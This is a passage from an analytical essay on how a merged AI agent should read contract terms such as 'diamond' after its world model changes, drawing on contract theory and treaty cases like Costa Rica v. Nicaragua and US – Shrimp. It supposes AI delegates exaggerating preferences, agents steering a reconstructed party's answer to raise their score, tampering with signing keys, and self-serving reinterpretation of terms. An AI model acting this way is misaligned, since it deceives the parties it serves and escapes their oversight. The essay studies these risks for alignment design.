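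The claims that help A's delegate depend on the utility curve. If utility is −1/x, the delegate gains by insisting that each stone counts as only a quarter of a diamond, which raises A's share from 50 units to 67. If utility is logarithmic, such claims about scale don't change A's share, but the delegate still gains by denying that 30 existing crystals were diamonds all along, because admitting it would cut A's share to 35.

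### Asking the original party, or reconstructing its answer

Armstrong advised that an agent whose goal has splintered should ask people which version they meant. But in the instruction "ask party A", "party A" is also a term from the old ontology. If an agent identifies its programmers as beings built of indivisible carbon atoms, and its new model contains only quantum fields, it can no longer identify the people it was supposed to ask.

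The term "party A" can also become ambiguous. An archive might hold A's code from the time of the merger, while another copy has been running ever since and has learned about isotopes. The two copies may disagree, and the contract doesn't specify which one is A.

The parties could identify A by something that depends less on any ontology, such as a secret cryptographic key, and count any message signed with it as A's answer. But this scheme, like any goal about signals, is vulnerable to tampering. An agent with control of all the resources could obtain the key as easily as it could rewire the diamond counter.

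If no original party is left to ask, the agent can try to predict what A would have said had it known the new facts. The agent needs a good model of how A reasoned, and it must choose how the imagined A learns those facts. An A that first hears that carbon-14 diamonds slowly turn to nitrogen may reject them, while one that first hears that they have the same bonds as ordinary diamonds may accept them.

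The agent can exploit this if the imagined A's answer determines which reading the agent is scored on. Suppose one explanation makes the imagined A accept the wider reading with probability 0.9, and another with probability 0.2. The agent expects a score of 10.8 from the first explanation and 7.9 from the second, so it will use the first. The parties would therefore have to choose the explanation before they know what the agent will have to explain.

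Even an accurate reconstruction of A may give a dishonest answer. If the imagined A knows that its answer will determine its share, it has the same reason to exaggerate as a living delegate, and an accurate prediction will include the exaggeration. A better question is what A would have done with its own resources before any merger. If it would have given up one old diamond only for five or more cheap crystals, a crystal is worth a fifth of a diamond to it. A would have gained nothing by misstating its preferences in that choice. However, the question has no answer if the party was too simple to have any settled disposition about isotopes.

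### A procedure written into the merger

A contract might be able to include a clause about something the parties can't describe. *Partial Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2019) develops a logic in which an agent can be aware of a concept without being aware of the properties that define it. A party that knows about diamonds but not neutrons is in this position. The logic also lets an agent reason about its own unawareness, because the agent can make statements about all properties, including ones it can't name.

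The parties could write a trigger such as "if an unknown property divides the stones we call diamonds, begin the following procedure". This clause is too broad, because any two stones differ in some property. The parties could limit it, for instance, to properties that change the cost of a diamond.

Economists have studied procedures for settling disputed meanings since at least the 1980s, because most real contracts leave out many things that might happen. A common explanation for these gaps is that nobody can foresee or describe every contingency. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that this explanation fails in the usual models, because parties who can't describe future events may lose nothing if they can assign probabilities to their future payoffs.

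#### Contracts about payoffs

The parties can write the contract in terms of payoffs and fill in the physical details later. Maskin and Tirole illustrate this with a seller who will supply one unit of a good, worth v to the buyer if it is the right good and 0 otherwise. When they sign, neither knows what the right good will be. The contract only has to let the seller describe a good later and let the buyer either accept it and pay v or reject it and pay nothing. The seller gets paid only by offering the right good, so they trade efficiently, and an advance payment can divide the gain.

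In the general version, the parties number the possible actions instead of describing them. They might agree to take action 2 if action 1 would give them payoffs of 8 and 5 and action 2 would give them 6 and 9. When the actions become known, someone has to report which physical action each number refers to and what that action is worth to each side. The difficulty is ensuring that these reports are truthful.

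Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, gives a simple way to test whether a report is true. One party reports a value, and the other may challenge it. If challenged, the reporter pays a fine and must choose between two options the challenger designed. The first is better for someone with the reported value, and the second is better for someone with the value the challenger suspects. If the reporter chooses the second option, the report was false. If the reporter chooses the first, the report was true, and the challenger pays a fine twice as large.

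This procedure would work on A's delegate. The delegate has claimed that a cheap crystal is as good as an old diamond, and B's delegate, which knows this is false, challenges it. After paying the fine, A's delegate must choose between 20 cheap crystals and 10 old diamonds. If its claim were true, the crystals would be worth 20 diamonds to it, but they are worth only 4, so it takes the diamonds. It has already lost the fine, so choosing the crystals to keep up the lie would only leave it worse off. If it expects all this, it reports honestly from the start. B's delegate has no reason to make false challenges, since it would lose more from them than it collects.

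Maskin and Tirole prove that, under suitable conditions, such a game gives the parties the same utilities as a contract that described every event. They also show that the parties normally don't have to list all the possible actions. One side can propose a single action, and the other accepts it because both know what would happen if they played the full game. In a merger, the agent or a delegate could similarly propose a reading of the disputed term, and the challenge would serve only as a threat.

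#### What the game can't recover

One condition is "welfare-neutrality", which requires the contract to treat two situations as equivalent if they differ only in ways that don't affect anyone's preferences. Maskin and Tirole give the example of a worker who makes a widget that comes out blue if the worker made an effort and red otherwise. A contract that mentioned colour could pay the worker for effort alone. If nobody foresaw the colours, the pay has to depend on the widget's quality, which is partly luck, so a worker who dislikes risk is worse off. No later game can get the parties to reveal the colour, because neither the buyer's nor the worker's preferences depend on it.

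The same condition creates a problem for a merged agent that Maskin and Tirole don't discuss. When each unit of the resource yields four times as many diamonds, A's square-root utility for every division of the resource doubles. This doesn't change A's preferences, so A would play any game of reports the same way before and after. But maximizing the weighted sum gives A 50 units before the change and 80 after. Unless the parties described the change in advance, no game of reports alone can produce both divisions.

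A rule that doesn't depend on the scale of each party's utility, such as Nash's bargaining solution, doesn't have this problem. A game in which the parties submit reports is therefore better suited to recovering a Nash-style bargain than to recovering a weighted sum with fixed weights.

### Which assumptions does an ontological shift break?

The most important assumption to fail is that parties can foresee their payoffs. A might foresee that diamonds could become four times cheaper. But when "diamond" splits into two kinds, A may have no defined utility for carbon-14 diamonds, even after it learns that they exist. In that case, A couldn't have listed the payoff in advance, and its delegate has no true value to report or misreport. Maskin concedes that one can argue he has "relied exceedingly heavily" on foreseeing payoffs. Tirole's (1999) survey discusses the tension between assuming that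 parties are rational and assuming that writing contracts is costly for them.

Both parties must also learn what has happened, and a court must be able to check whether a proposed action is possible. After a merger, the delegates learn about isotopes only if the agent tells them or they investigate for themselves. If the agent says that old diamonds have become impossible to make, no outside court can check that claim.

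The game needs a fallback, such as not trading, that the parties can describe in advance and that stays possible whatever happens. For a merger, this could be "spend 50 units on each party under the old terms". That may work after a discovery about isotopes, but it means little if A's term no longer refers to anything. Fines also fail in that case, because A's delegate gains nothing from any plan and so loses nothing by making false claims.

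The assumption that the parties can't renegotiate may hold better for a merged agent than for two separate parties. In the basic game, a failed challenger's fine has to go to a third party, since otherwise the reporter would have a reason to make honest challenges fail. But two parties about to pay an outsider would rather cancel the contract and split the money. Some economists cite this as a reason contracts remain incomplete. *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) replies to earlier versions of Maskin and Tirole's argument with a model intended to give incomplete contracts a rigorous basis.

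Maskin objects that this reply depends on the parties not minding risk. If they are risk-averse, a failed challenger can instead face an equal chance of paying or receiving a large sum. This gamble hurts the challenger but gives the other side nothing on average. In the diamond example the penalty is limited because each party has only 50 units to lose. The harshest such gamble, an equal chance of gaining or losing all 50, cuts a party's expected utility from 7.07 to 5.

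An agent that can fix its policy at the start could commit to the fines, and there would be no rival court to enforce a second contract. The merger therefore removes the obstacle that economists have argued about most, but the parties still can't foresee their payoffs.

### When one party foresees more

A procedure can be no fairer than the negotiations that produced it, and one party may have known more going into them. *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 2008) studies a buyer and a seller who start from a standard design that may turn out to be wrong. They know something could go wrong but not what. Either can put more effort into thinking before signing, and describing a better design is enough to reveal that the standard one is wrong.

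In an illustrative example, a design is worth 100 to the buyer and costs 40 to make, and the two sides split any gain equally. There is a 20% chance that the standard design is wrong, which would make it worth only 70. Fixing it later costs 10, while specifying the right design at the start costs nothing extra. If the standard design is wrong, the repair adds 30 in value at a cost of 10, so the buyer pays 20 and the seller makes a profit of 10. The buyer suspects this might happen, so the price of the standard design is 67 instead of 70.

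If a seller discovers the problem before signing, revealing it gives both sides 30, while keeping quiet gives the seller 37 and the buyer 13. A seller who knows nothing gets 29 on average, the same as the buyer, because the lower price offsets the later profit. Silence therefore benefits the seller only when the seller knows something the buyer doesn't.

Tirole concludes that each side tends to look for problems that would hurt it and benefit the other side, and that some of this effort is wasted. If fixing the design later cost nothing, all of the effort would be wasted, because it would only change who gets the money. A buyer does best when it is good at finding such problems but doesn't appear to be.

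His model also covers disputes over the letter and spirit of a contract. The seller may find a way to meet the written requirement that is cheaper but that the buyer likes less. If the buyer would lose more than the seller would save, the buyer pays the seller to respect the spirit of the contract, and the seller gains from the loose wording. The cheap crystals similarly satisfy the letter of A's term. After a full merger, though, A has nothing left to offer in exchange for respecting the term's spirit.

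An AI can also gain by withholding information before a merger. Suppose A would be happy with the cheap crystals and already suspects that someone will find them. If A tells B, they can choose weights that will keep the division at 50–50, which gives A a utility of 14.1 and B 7.07. If A keeps quiet, the equal weights stand, and A ends up with 17.9 and B with 4.47.

#### A party that doesn't know it is missing something

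Tirole's buyer gets a discount because she knows her knowledge has gaps. The insurance customer in Filiz-Ozbay's *Incorporating Unawareness into Contract Theory* (2011) gets no such discount, because she believes she has thought of every way her property could be harmed. She has thought of only some of them, while the insurer knows them all. If the policy mentions one she hadn't thought of, such as a tsunami, she has to guess how likely it is, partly from the terms of the offer.

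The insurer can profit from her ignorance even on the risks she has thought of. Suppose a house has a 10% chance of burning down, a 10% chance of flood damage and an 80% chance of neither. An owner who has never thought of floods divides all the probability between the other two outcomes in proportion, and so puts the chance of a fire at 11.1%. A fire policy looks fairly priced to her even if she pays 11% more than it costs the insurer on average. She also has no cover if a flood comes.

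Filiz-Ozbay shows that there is always an equilibrium (an outcome in which nobody gains by acting differently alone) where the insurer hides something, but there may be none with full disclosure. Courts can protect customers against deliberate concealment, but only if someone proves that the insurer left out the risk on purpose, which is hard. Proving intent might be easier with a merged agent if a monitor could inspect its internal workings.

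Competition also helps. When several insurers know the same risks, there is always an equilibrium in which one offers full cover at no profit and mentions every risk, although there are sometimes also equilibria with incomplete policies. The nearest equivalent after a merger is to let each party's delegate explain new discoveries to the other party's delegate. B's delegate has good reason to tell A's delegate that the cheap crystals aren't diamonds, because B loses if the agent counts them as diamonds. But it has no such reason to mention a distinction that would leave B with fewer resources.

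Before signing, the less informed party can learn from the offer itself. *Contractual traps* models parties who may not know what they are entitled to decide. They try to infer what they don't know from the contract on offer, judge how reasonable it looks, and may gather evidence to avoid a trap. In a merger, B should be suspicious if an equally strong A offers to accept a weight of 0.4. That weight would give A only 31 units at today's costs, but 64 if diamonds cost a quarter as much.

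## What happened when words in treaties changed their meaning?

Treaties are the closest real counterpart to a merger contract. States often intend them to last indefinitely, and the wording often stays in force after the circumstances in which it was written have changed. Economists study what parties could write into a contract beforehand to settle disputes over meaning, while treaty cases show what judges did when the parties had written nothing about it. None of the rulings below concerns AI, and the comparisons with a merged agent are inferences.

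### Tourists on the San Juan River

For about 140 kilometres, the southern bank of the San Juan River is the border between Nicaragua and Costa Rica. The two countries went to war with each other in the 1850s and settled their differences in April 1858 with a boundary treaty. It gave Nicaragua sovereignty over the water up to the Costa Rican bank, and gave Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate this stretch freely "con objetos de comercio".

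According to Nicaragua, nobody was carrying tourists there in 1858. It counted 711 tourists on Costa Rican trips in 1998 and 2,590 in 2004. Nicaragua had begun charging passengers on Costa Rican boats in the mid-1990s, and in 2005 Costa Rica sued at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states.

The ICJ's *Dispute regarding Navigational and Related Rights (Costa Rica v. Nicaragua)* (2009) resolves two ambiguities in the Spanish phrase "con objetos de comercio". The first is whether "objetos" means things or purposes. Nicaragua read the phrase as "with articles of trade", which would protect only cargo boats, and Costa Rica read it as "for the purposes of commerce". The Court agreed with Costa Rica because the sentence continues "with Nicaragua or with the interior of Costa Rica", which makes sense after "commerce" but not after "articles".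 Both countries had also used "for the purposes of commerce" in English translations they submitted to an arbitrator in 1887. This ambiguity existed when the treaty was written, so evidence from the time could settle it.

"Comercio" was harder, because its meaning may have changed. Nicaragua argued that in 1858 the word covered only buying and selling goods. It admitted that boats were already running a very profitable passenger service on the river, but said that people didn't call this commerce. Costa Rica wanted a much wider reading, and cited nineteenth-century dictionaries that gave "communication and dealings" between people as a second meaning. That would have covered villagers' visits and boats carrying public officials. The Court rejected this reading because it would have covered virtually all navigation, which would have made it pointless to mention commerce.

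The Court also rejected Nicaragua's reading. It held that even if "commerce" had meant only trade in goods in 1858, the present meaning applies. Carrying people, including tourists, therefore counts as commerce if someone pays the boat operator more than a token price, but operating police boats does not.

Costa Rica gained most from this. Nicaragua could no longer require passengers on these boats to buy tourist cards or charge the boats for departure certificates, and the Court ruled by nine votes to five that it could not demand visas. But the Court let Nicaragua's side of the bargain evolve too, accepting environmental protection as a legitimate reason to regulate the river, although nobody in 1858 could have anticipated that interest. Nicaragua may still stop boats as they enter and leave, check identities and set timetables.

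In its reasoning on "commerce", the Court kept the treaty's words and let the benefits shift, without asking whether the wider right upset the balance struck in 1858 or what Nicaragua would have wanted in exchange. Similarly, a merged agent with fixed weights keeps those weights even when the division of resources shifts.

### The presumption that generic words evolve

The Court's rule applies when the parties used a generic term, such as a word for a class of activity, in a treaty of very long or unlimited duration. They must have known that the term's meaning was likely to change, and a court should presume, as a general rule, that they wanted it to. On this view, a judge who applies the present meaning is following the parties' original intention.

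The presumption comes from a 1978 case between Greece and Turkey. Greece had accepted a 1928 treaty on settling disputes, but had excluded disputes about its "territorial status". When it sued Turkey over the continental shelf, the Court held that the meaning of "territorial status" changed as the law developed, so the term included rights over the shelf that the law had recognised only later. Greece's exclusion therefore kept its own case out of court, which shows that an evolving meaning can hurt the party that chose the term.

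*Declaration of Judge ad hoc Guillaume* (Guillaume, 2009) lists cases in which tribunals kept a treaty term's original meaning and cases in which they let it evolve. Tribunals kept the original meaning of "centre of the main channel" in an 1890 treaty, of a river's "mouth", and of "dispute" in old treaties between the United States and Morocco. They allowed the meaning to evolve for the "sacred trust" under which the League of Nations placed certain territories, and for environmental clauses in a 1977 treaty. Most of the terms that kept their original meaning describe where a border runs, so changing their meaning would move the border.

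A 1989 arbitration award let later law change the scope of a treaty in one respect but not in another. France and Portugal had agreed a sea boundary in 1960 for what are now Senegal and Guinea-Bissau. The tribunal held that the agreement didn't divide exclusive economic zones, the wide belts of sea in which a state controls fishing and other resources, because no such zones existed in 1960. It did divide the continental shelf as later law defined it, because lawyers in 1960 already knew that the shelf's outer limit could move. In a merger, the same reasoning would let A's term follow changes in a concept that A knew was unsettled, but would not extend the term to a category that nobody had thought of when the merger was agreed.

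#### Objections from the bench

Skotnikov (2009), a judge on the same case, made the sharpest criticism in *Separate Opinion of Judge Skotnikov*. He pointed out that neither side had produced any evidence that the parties wanted the meaning of "commerce" to evolve. Nicaragua was making an exception to its own sovereignty, and would hardly have wanted that exception to grow by itself. He also argued that a generic word in a perpetual treaty doesn't imply an evolving meaning, since two states can agree to be bound forever by what "commerce" meant in 1858. He accused the majority of a "mechanical application" of the 1978 ruling.

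Guillaume had similar doubts. The Court accepted that judges shouldn't presume limits on a state's sovereignty, and he thought it should therefore have read Costa Rica's right narrowly. He also quoted the argument that law that didn't yet exist can't have influenced what the parties intended.

I think the critics are right about the logic, and that the presumption is better understood as a default rule than as a finding about what the parties wanted. A default rule is fair to parties who know about it and can contract out of it, but Nicaragua couldn't have done so in 1858, 120 years before the Greek case.

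Yet both judges agreed that carrying tourists counted as commerce. Skotnikov thought "commerce" originally meant trade in goods, but he relied on what the two countries did later. Costa Rican operators had been carrying tourists for at least a decade. Nicaragua had regulated them and never protested, although it had objected repeatedly to police boats, and the two countries' tourism ministers had signed an agreement in 1994. Guillaume relied on the original meaning. In the mid-nineteenth century, emigrants from the east coast of the United States paid boatmen to take them across Nicaragua by river and lake on their way to California, so he thought the drafters probably had paying passengers in mind.

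The judges voted unanimously on tourists, though they used three different rules to read the word. The case is therefore good evidence of how judges justify an evolving meaning, but it does little to show that the choice of rule determined who won.

#### The villagers

About 450 people lived on the Costa Rican bank, and they used the river to reach schools and doctors. Since nobody paid for these trips, they weren't commerce even in the modern sense. The Court protected these trips anyway, by thirteen votes to one. It reasoned that people already lived there and travelled by river in 1858, and that the two countries can't have meant to stop them when drawing the border along the bank.

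Guillaume, the one dissenter, sympathised with the villagers but called the reasoning "extremely weak". He thought the treaty allowed free navigation only for commerce, and that the Court could at most have found a duty to negotiate. His objection would also apply to a merged agent that inferred unwritten protections for a party from the contract as a whole. The party might welcome the protection, but the agent would be adding a clause the parties never negotiated.

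### Music without discs

When China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001, it listed the service industries it would open to foreign companies. One entry was "sound recording distribution services", under which foreign companies could distribute music through joint ventures with Chinese ones. China didn't let them distribute it over the internet, and in April 2007 the United States began a dispute over this and other restrictions.

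IELP Blog's *Technological Change and the Timing of GATS Schedules* (2009) reports that the United States read the entry as covering recorded sound "whether as a physical or non-physical product". China argued that it covered only recordings on physical media such as CDs. China also appealed to *in dubio mitius*, the principle that a judge in doubt should choose the reading that burdens the obliged state least. Obligations would rarely grow under this principle, which makes it the opposite of the ICJ's default.

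China lost before the panel and on appeal. In *China – Publications and Audiovisual Products* (2009), the WTO Appellate Body relied mainly on the dictionary meaning of the words, the rest of China's list and the purpose of the agreement. It added two points that match the ICJ's two conditions: "sound recording" and "distribution" are generic enough for what they cover to change over time, and WTO commitments have no end date.

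It had another reason, which doesn't arise in a treaty between two countries. WTO members joined at different times, and many used the same words in their lists of commitments. If each list kept the meaning its words had on the day that country signed, identical commitments would oblige different countries to do different things. A merged agent that admitted new parties over the years would face the same problem if several terms of its utility function contained "diamond". It could tolerate the inconsistency more easily, though, because it can store a separate definition for each party.

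The foreign music companies gained, at least on paper. IP-Watch's *WTO Adopts Appellate Body Report on US China Film Distribution Dispute* (2010) records that WTO members adopted the ruling on 19 January 2010 and expected China to change its rules. But the case is a mild example of a changing world, because the file-sharing service Napster had begun spreading music online in 1999, and China could have written "on physical media" in its list if that was what it meant. A party that merges before anyone has heard of isotopes can't protect itself by adding a similar qualifier.

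### Are turtles an exhaustible resource?

A third dispute is closer to a change of world model, because the tribunal relied partly on science. Since 1947, the main agreement on trade in goods has let countries restrict trade to conserve "exhaustible natural resources". The United States used this exception to justify banning shrimp from countries whose protection of sea turtles from fishing nets wasn't comparable to its own. India, Pakistan and Thailand replied that "exhaustible" referred to finite resources such as minerals, not to turtles, which reproduce.

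In *US – Shrimp* (1998), the WTO Appellate Body agreed with the United States that "exhaustible natural resources" includes living species. It cited modern biology, which has shown that species can run out too, often because of human activity. It also relied on later environmental treaties and on the preamble to the 1994 agreement that created the WTO, which mentions sustainable development. The United States still lost the case because it had applied its ban on shrimp imports unfairly between countries.

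The tribunal's reading depended on a value judgement as well as the new biology. People could agree that turtles may die out and still disagree about whether the 1947 trade agreement was meant to cover them, just as two agents can agree about chimpanzee brains and disagree about whether chimpanzees are persons. The value judgement came from the tribunal's other sources, the preamble and the environmental treaties.

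Thailand objected that an "evolutionary" approach encroached on the members' right to decide what they had agreed to, according to SUNS (1998), a newsletter on trade and development. Gokhale (2025) criticizes the Appellate Body for declaring "natural resources" evolutionary by definition without giving a test for when a term is generic, so that a tribunal could treat almost any term this way.

The ICJ describes a generic term as a word for a class of activity, which doesn't rule out much. "Diamond" names a class of thing, so it would presumably count as generic, while "mined diamond from the northern pit" might not. A merged agent that had to decide which terms are generic could widen any term that was hard to satisfy as written.

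### Ending the treaty instead of translating it

Article 62 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also allows a state to withdraw from a treaty after a "fundamental change of circumstances" that the parties didn't foresee. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis for the parties' consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62* explains that this rule is well-established customary law, but that states can invoke it only in exceptional circumstances.

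A state can't use the rule if its own breach caused the change or if the treaty establishes a boundary. The 1858 treaty established one, so Nicaragua couldn't have ended it by arguing that tourism had transformed the river.

Hungary made this argument in a case that the ICJ decided in 1997. It had agreed with Czechoslovakia in 1977 to build dams and locks on the Danube, then abandoned the work. It cited political changes in eastern Europe, the project's declining economic value and new knowledge about environmental damage. The Court held that even together these changes didn't radically transform Hungary's obligations. It also found that new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, since the treaty had clauses that allowed the parties to adapt the project. Guillaume's list of evolving terms includes these clauses. The more a treaty's terms can evolve, the harder it seems to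 be for a party to claim that a change releases it from the treaty.

Suppose a merger contract had an exit clause that let either party leave with half of the resources. If crystals that take a quarter as many resources to make came to count as diamonds, B's share would fall from 50 units to 20 with square-root utilities, and B would leave at once to make 50 staples again. To keep B, the agent would have to give it at least 50 units, so the weights would no longer determine the division. A narrow clause like Article 62 avoids this problem but might not help B, since a court could well decide that a smaller share of staples isn't a radical transformation.

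If A's term became empty, the clause would more plausibly apply. But A would gain little by leaving, because even an agent built to serve A alone couldn't use the 50 units for anything A wanted.

### What would carry over to a merger?

Guillaume observed that states rarely specify whether they mean to fix the meaning of their words for all time. Parties to a merger could easily avoid this omission by marking each word in their terms as fixed or evolving. But fixing the meaning of "diamond" would still leave the carbon-14 question open.

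Marking a term as evolving raises a different problem. The judges could look for the present meaning of "commerce" because millions of people use the word, and neither Costa Rica nor Nicaragua controls how they use it. The merged agent might be the only one still talking about diamonds. The present meaning of "diamond" would then be whatever the agent's new ontology made it, and the presumption would let the agent choose the reading.

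The states in these cases could also object. Skotnikov could treat Nicaragua's silence about tourist boats as consent only because Nicaragua was able to protest, and did protest about police boats. A party that no longer exists can't protest, so a merged agent can't infer consent from its silence.

The original signatories don't always have to survive for both sides of a dispute over a treaty to be argued. Botswana and Namibia argued over the 1890 treaty between Britain and Germany, and Guinea-Bissau and Senegal over one between France and Portugal. In each case, successors with opposed interests argued for the rival readings. After a merger, a delegate for each party could do the same.

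States can also avoid the court. In 2001 Nicaragua announced that it would no longer accept the ICJ's jurisdiction over treaties made before 1901. The next year it agreed to suspend this change for three years, and Costa Rica promised not to sue during that time. Costa Rica filed its case when the three years ended. It won, but the dispute continued. According to the summary of a later judgment, reproduced by Open Casebook, the Court found that Nicaragua had again breached Costa Rica's navigation rights. Costa Rica still existed, so it could notice the breaches and go back to court.

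The judges also had no stake in the river. Each country could choose one judge for the case, and even Guillaume, Nicaragua's choice, voted that tourists counted as commerce. A merged agent that interpreted its own contract would have a stake, because its interpretation would affect its score.
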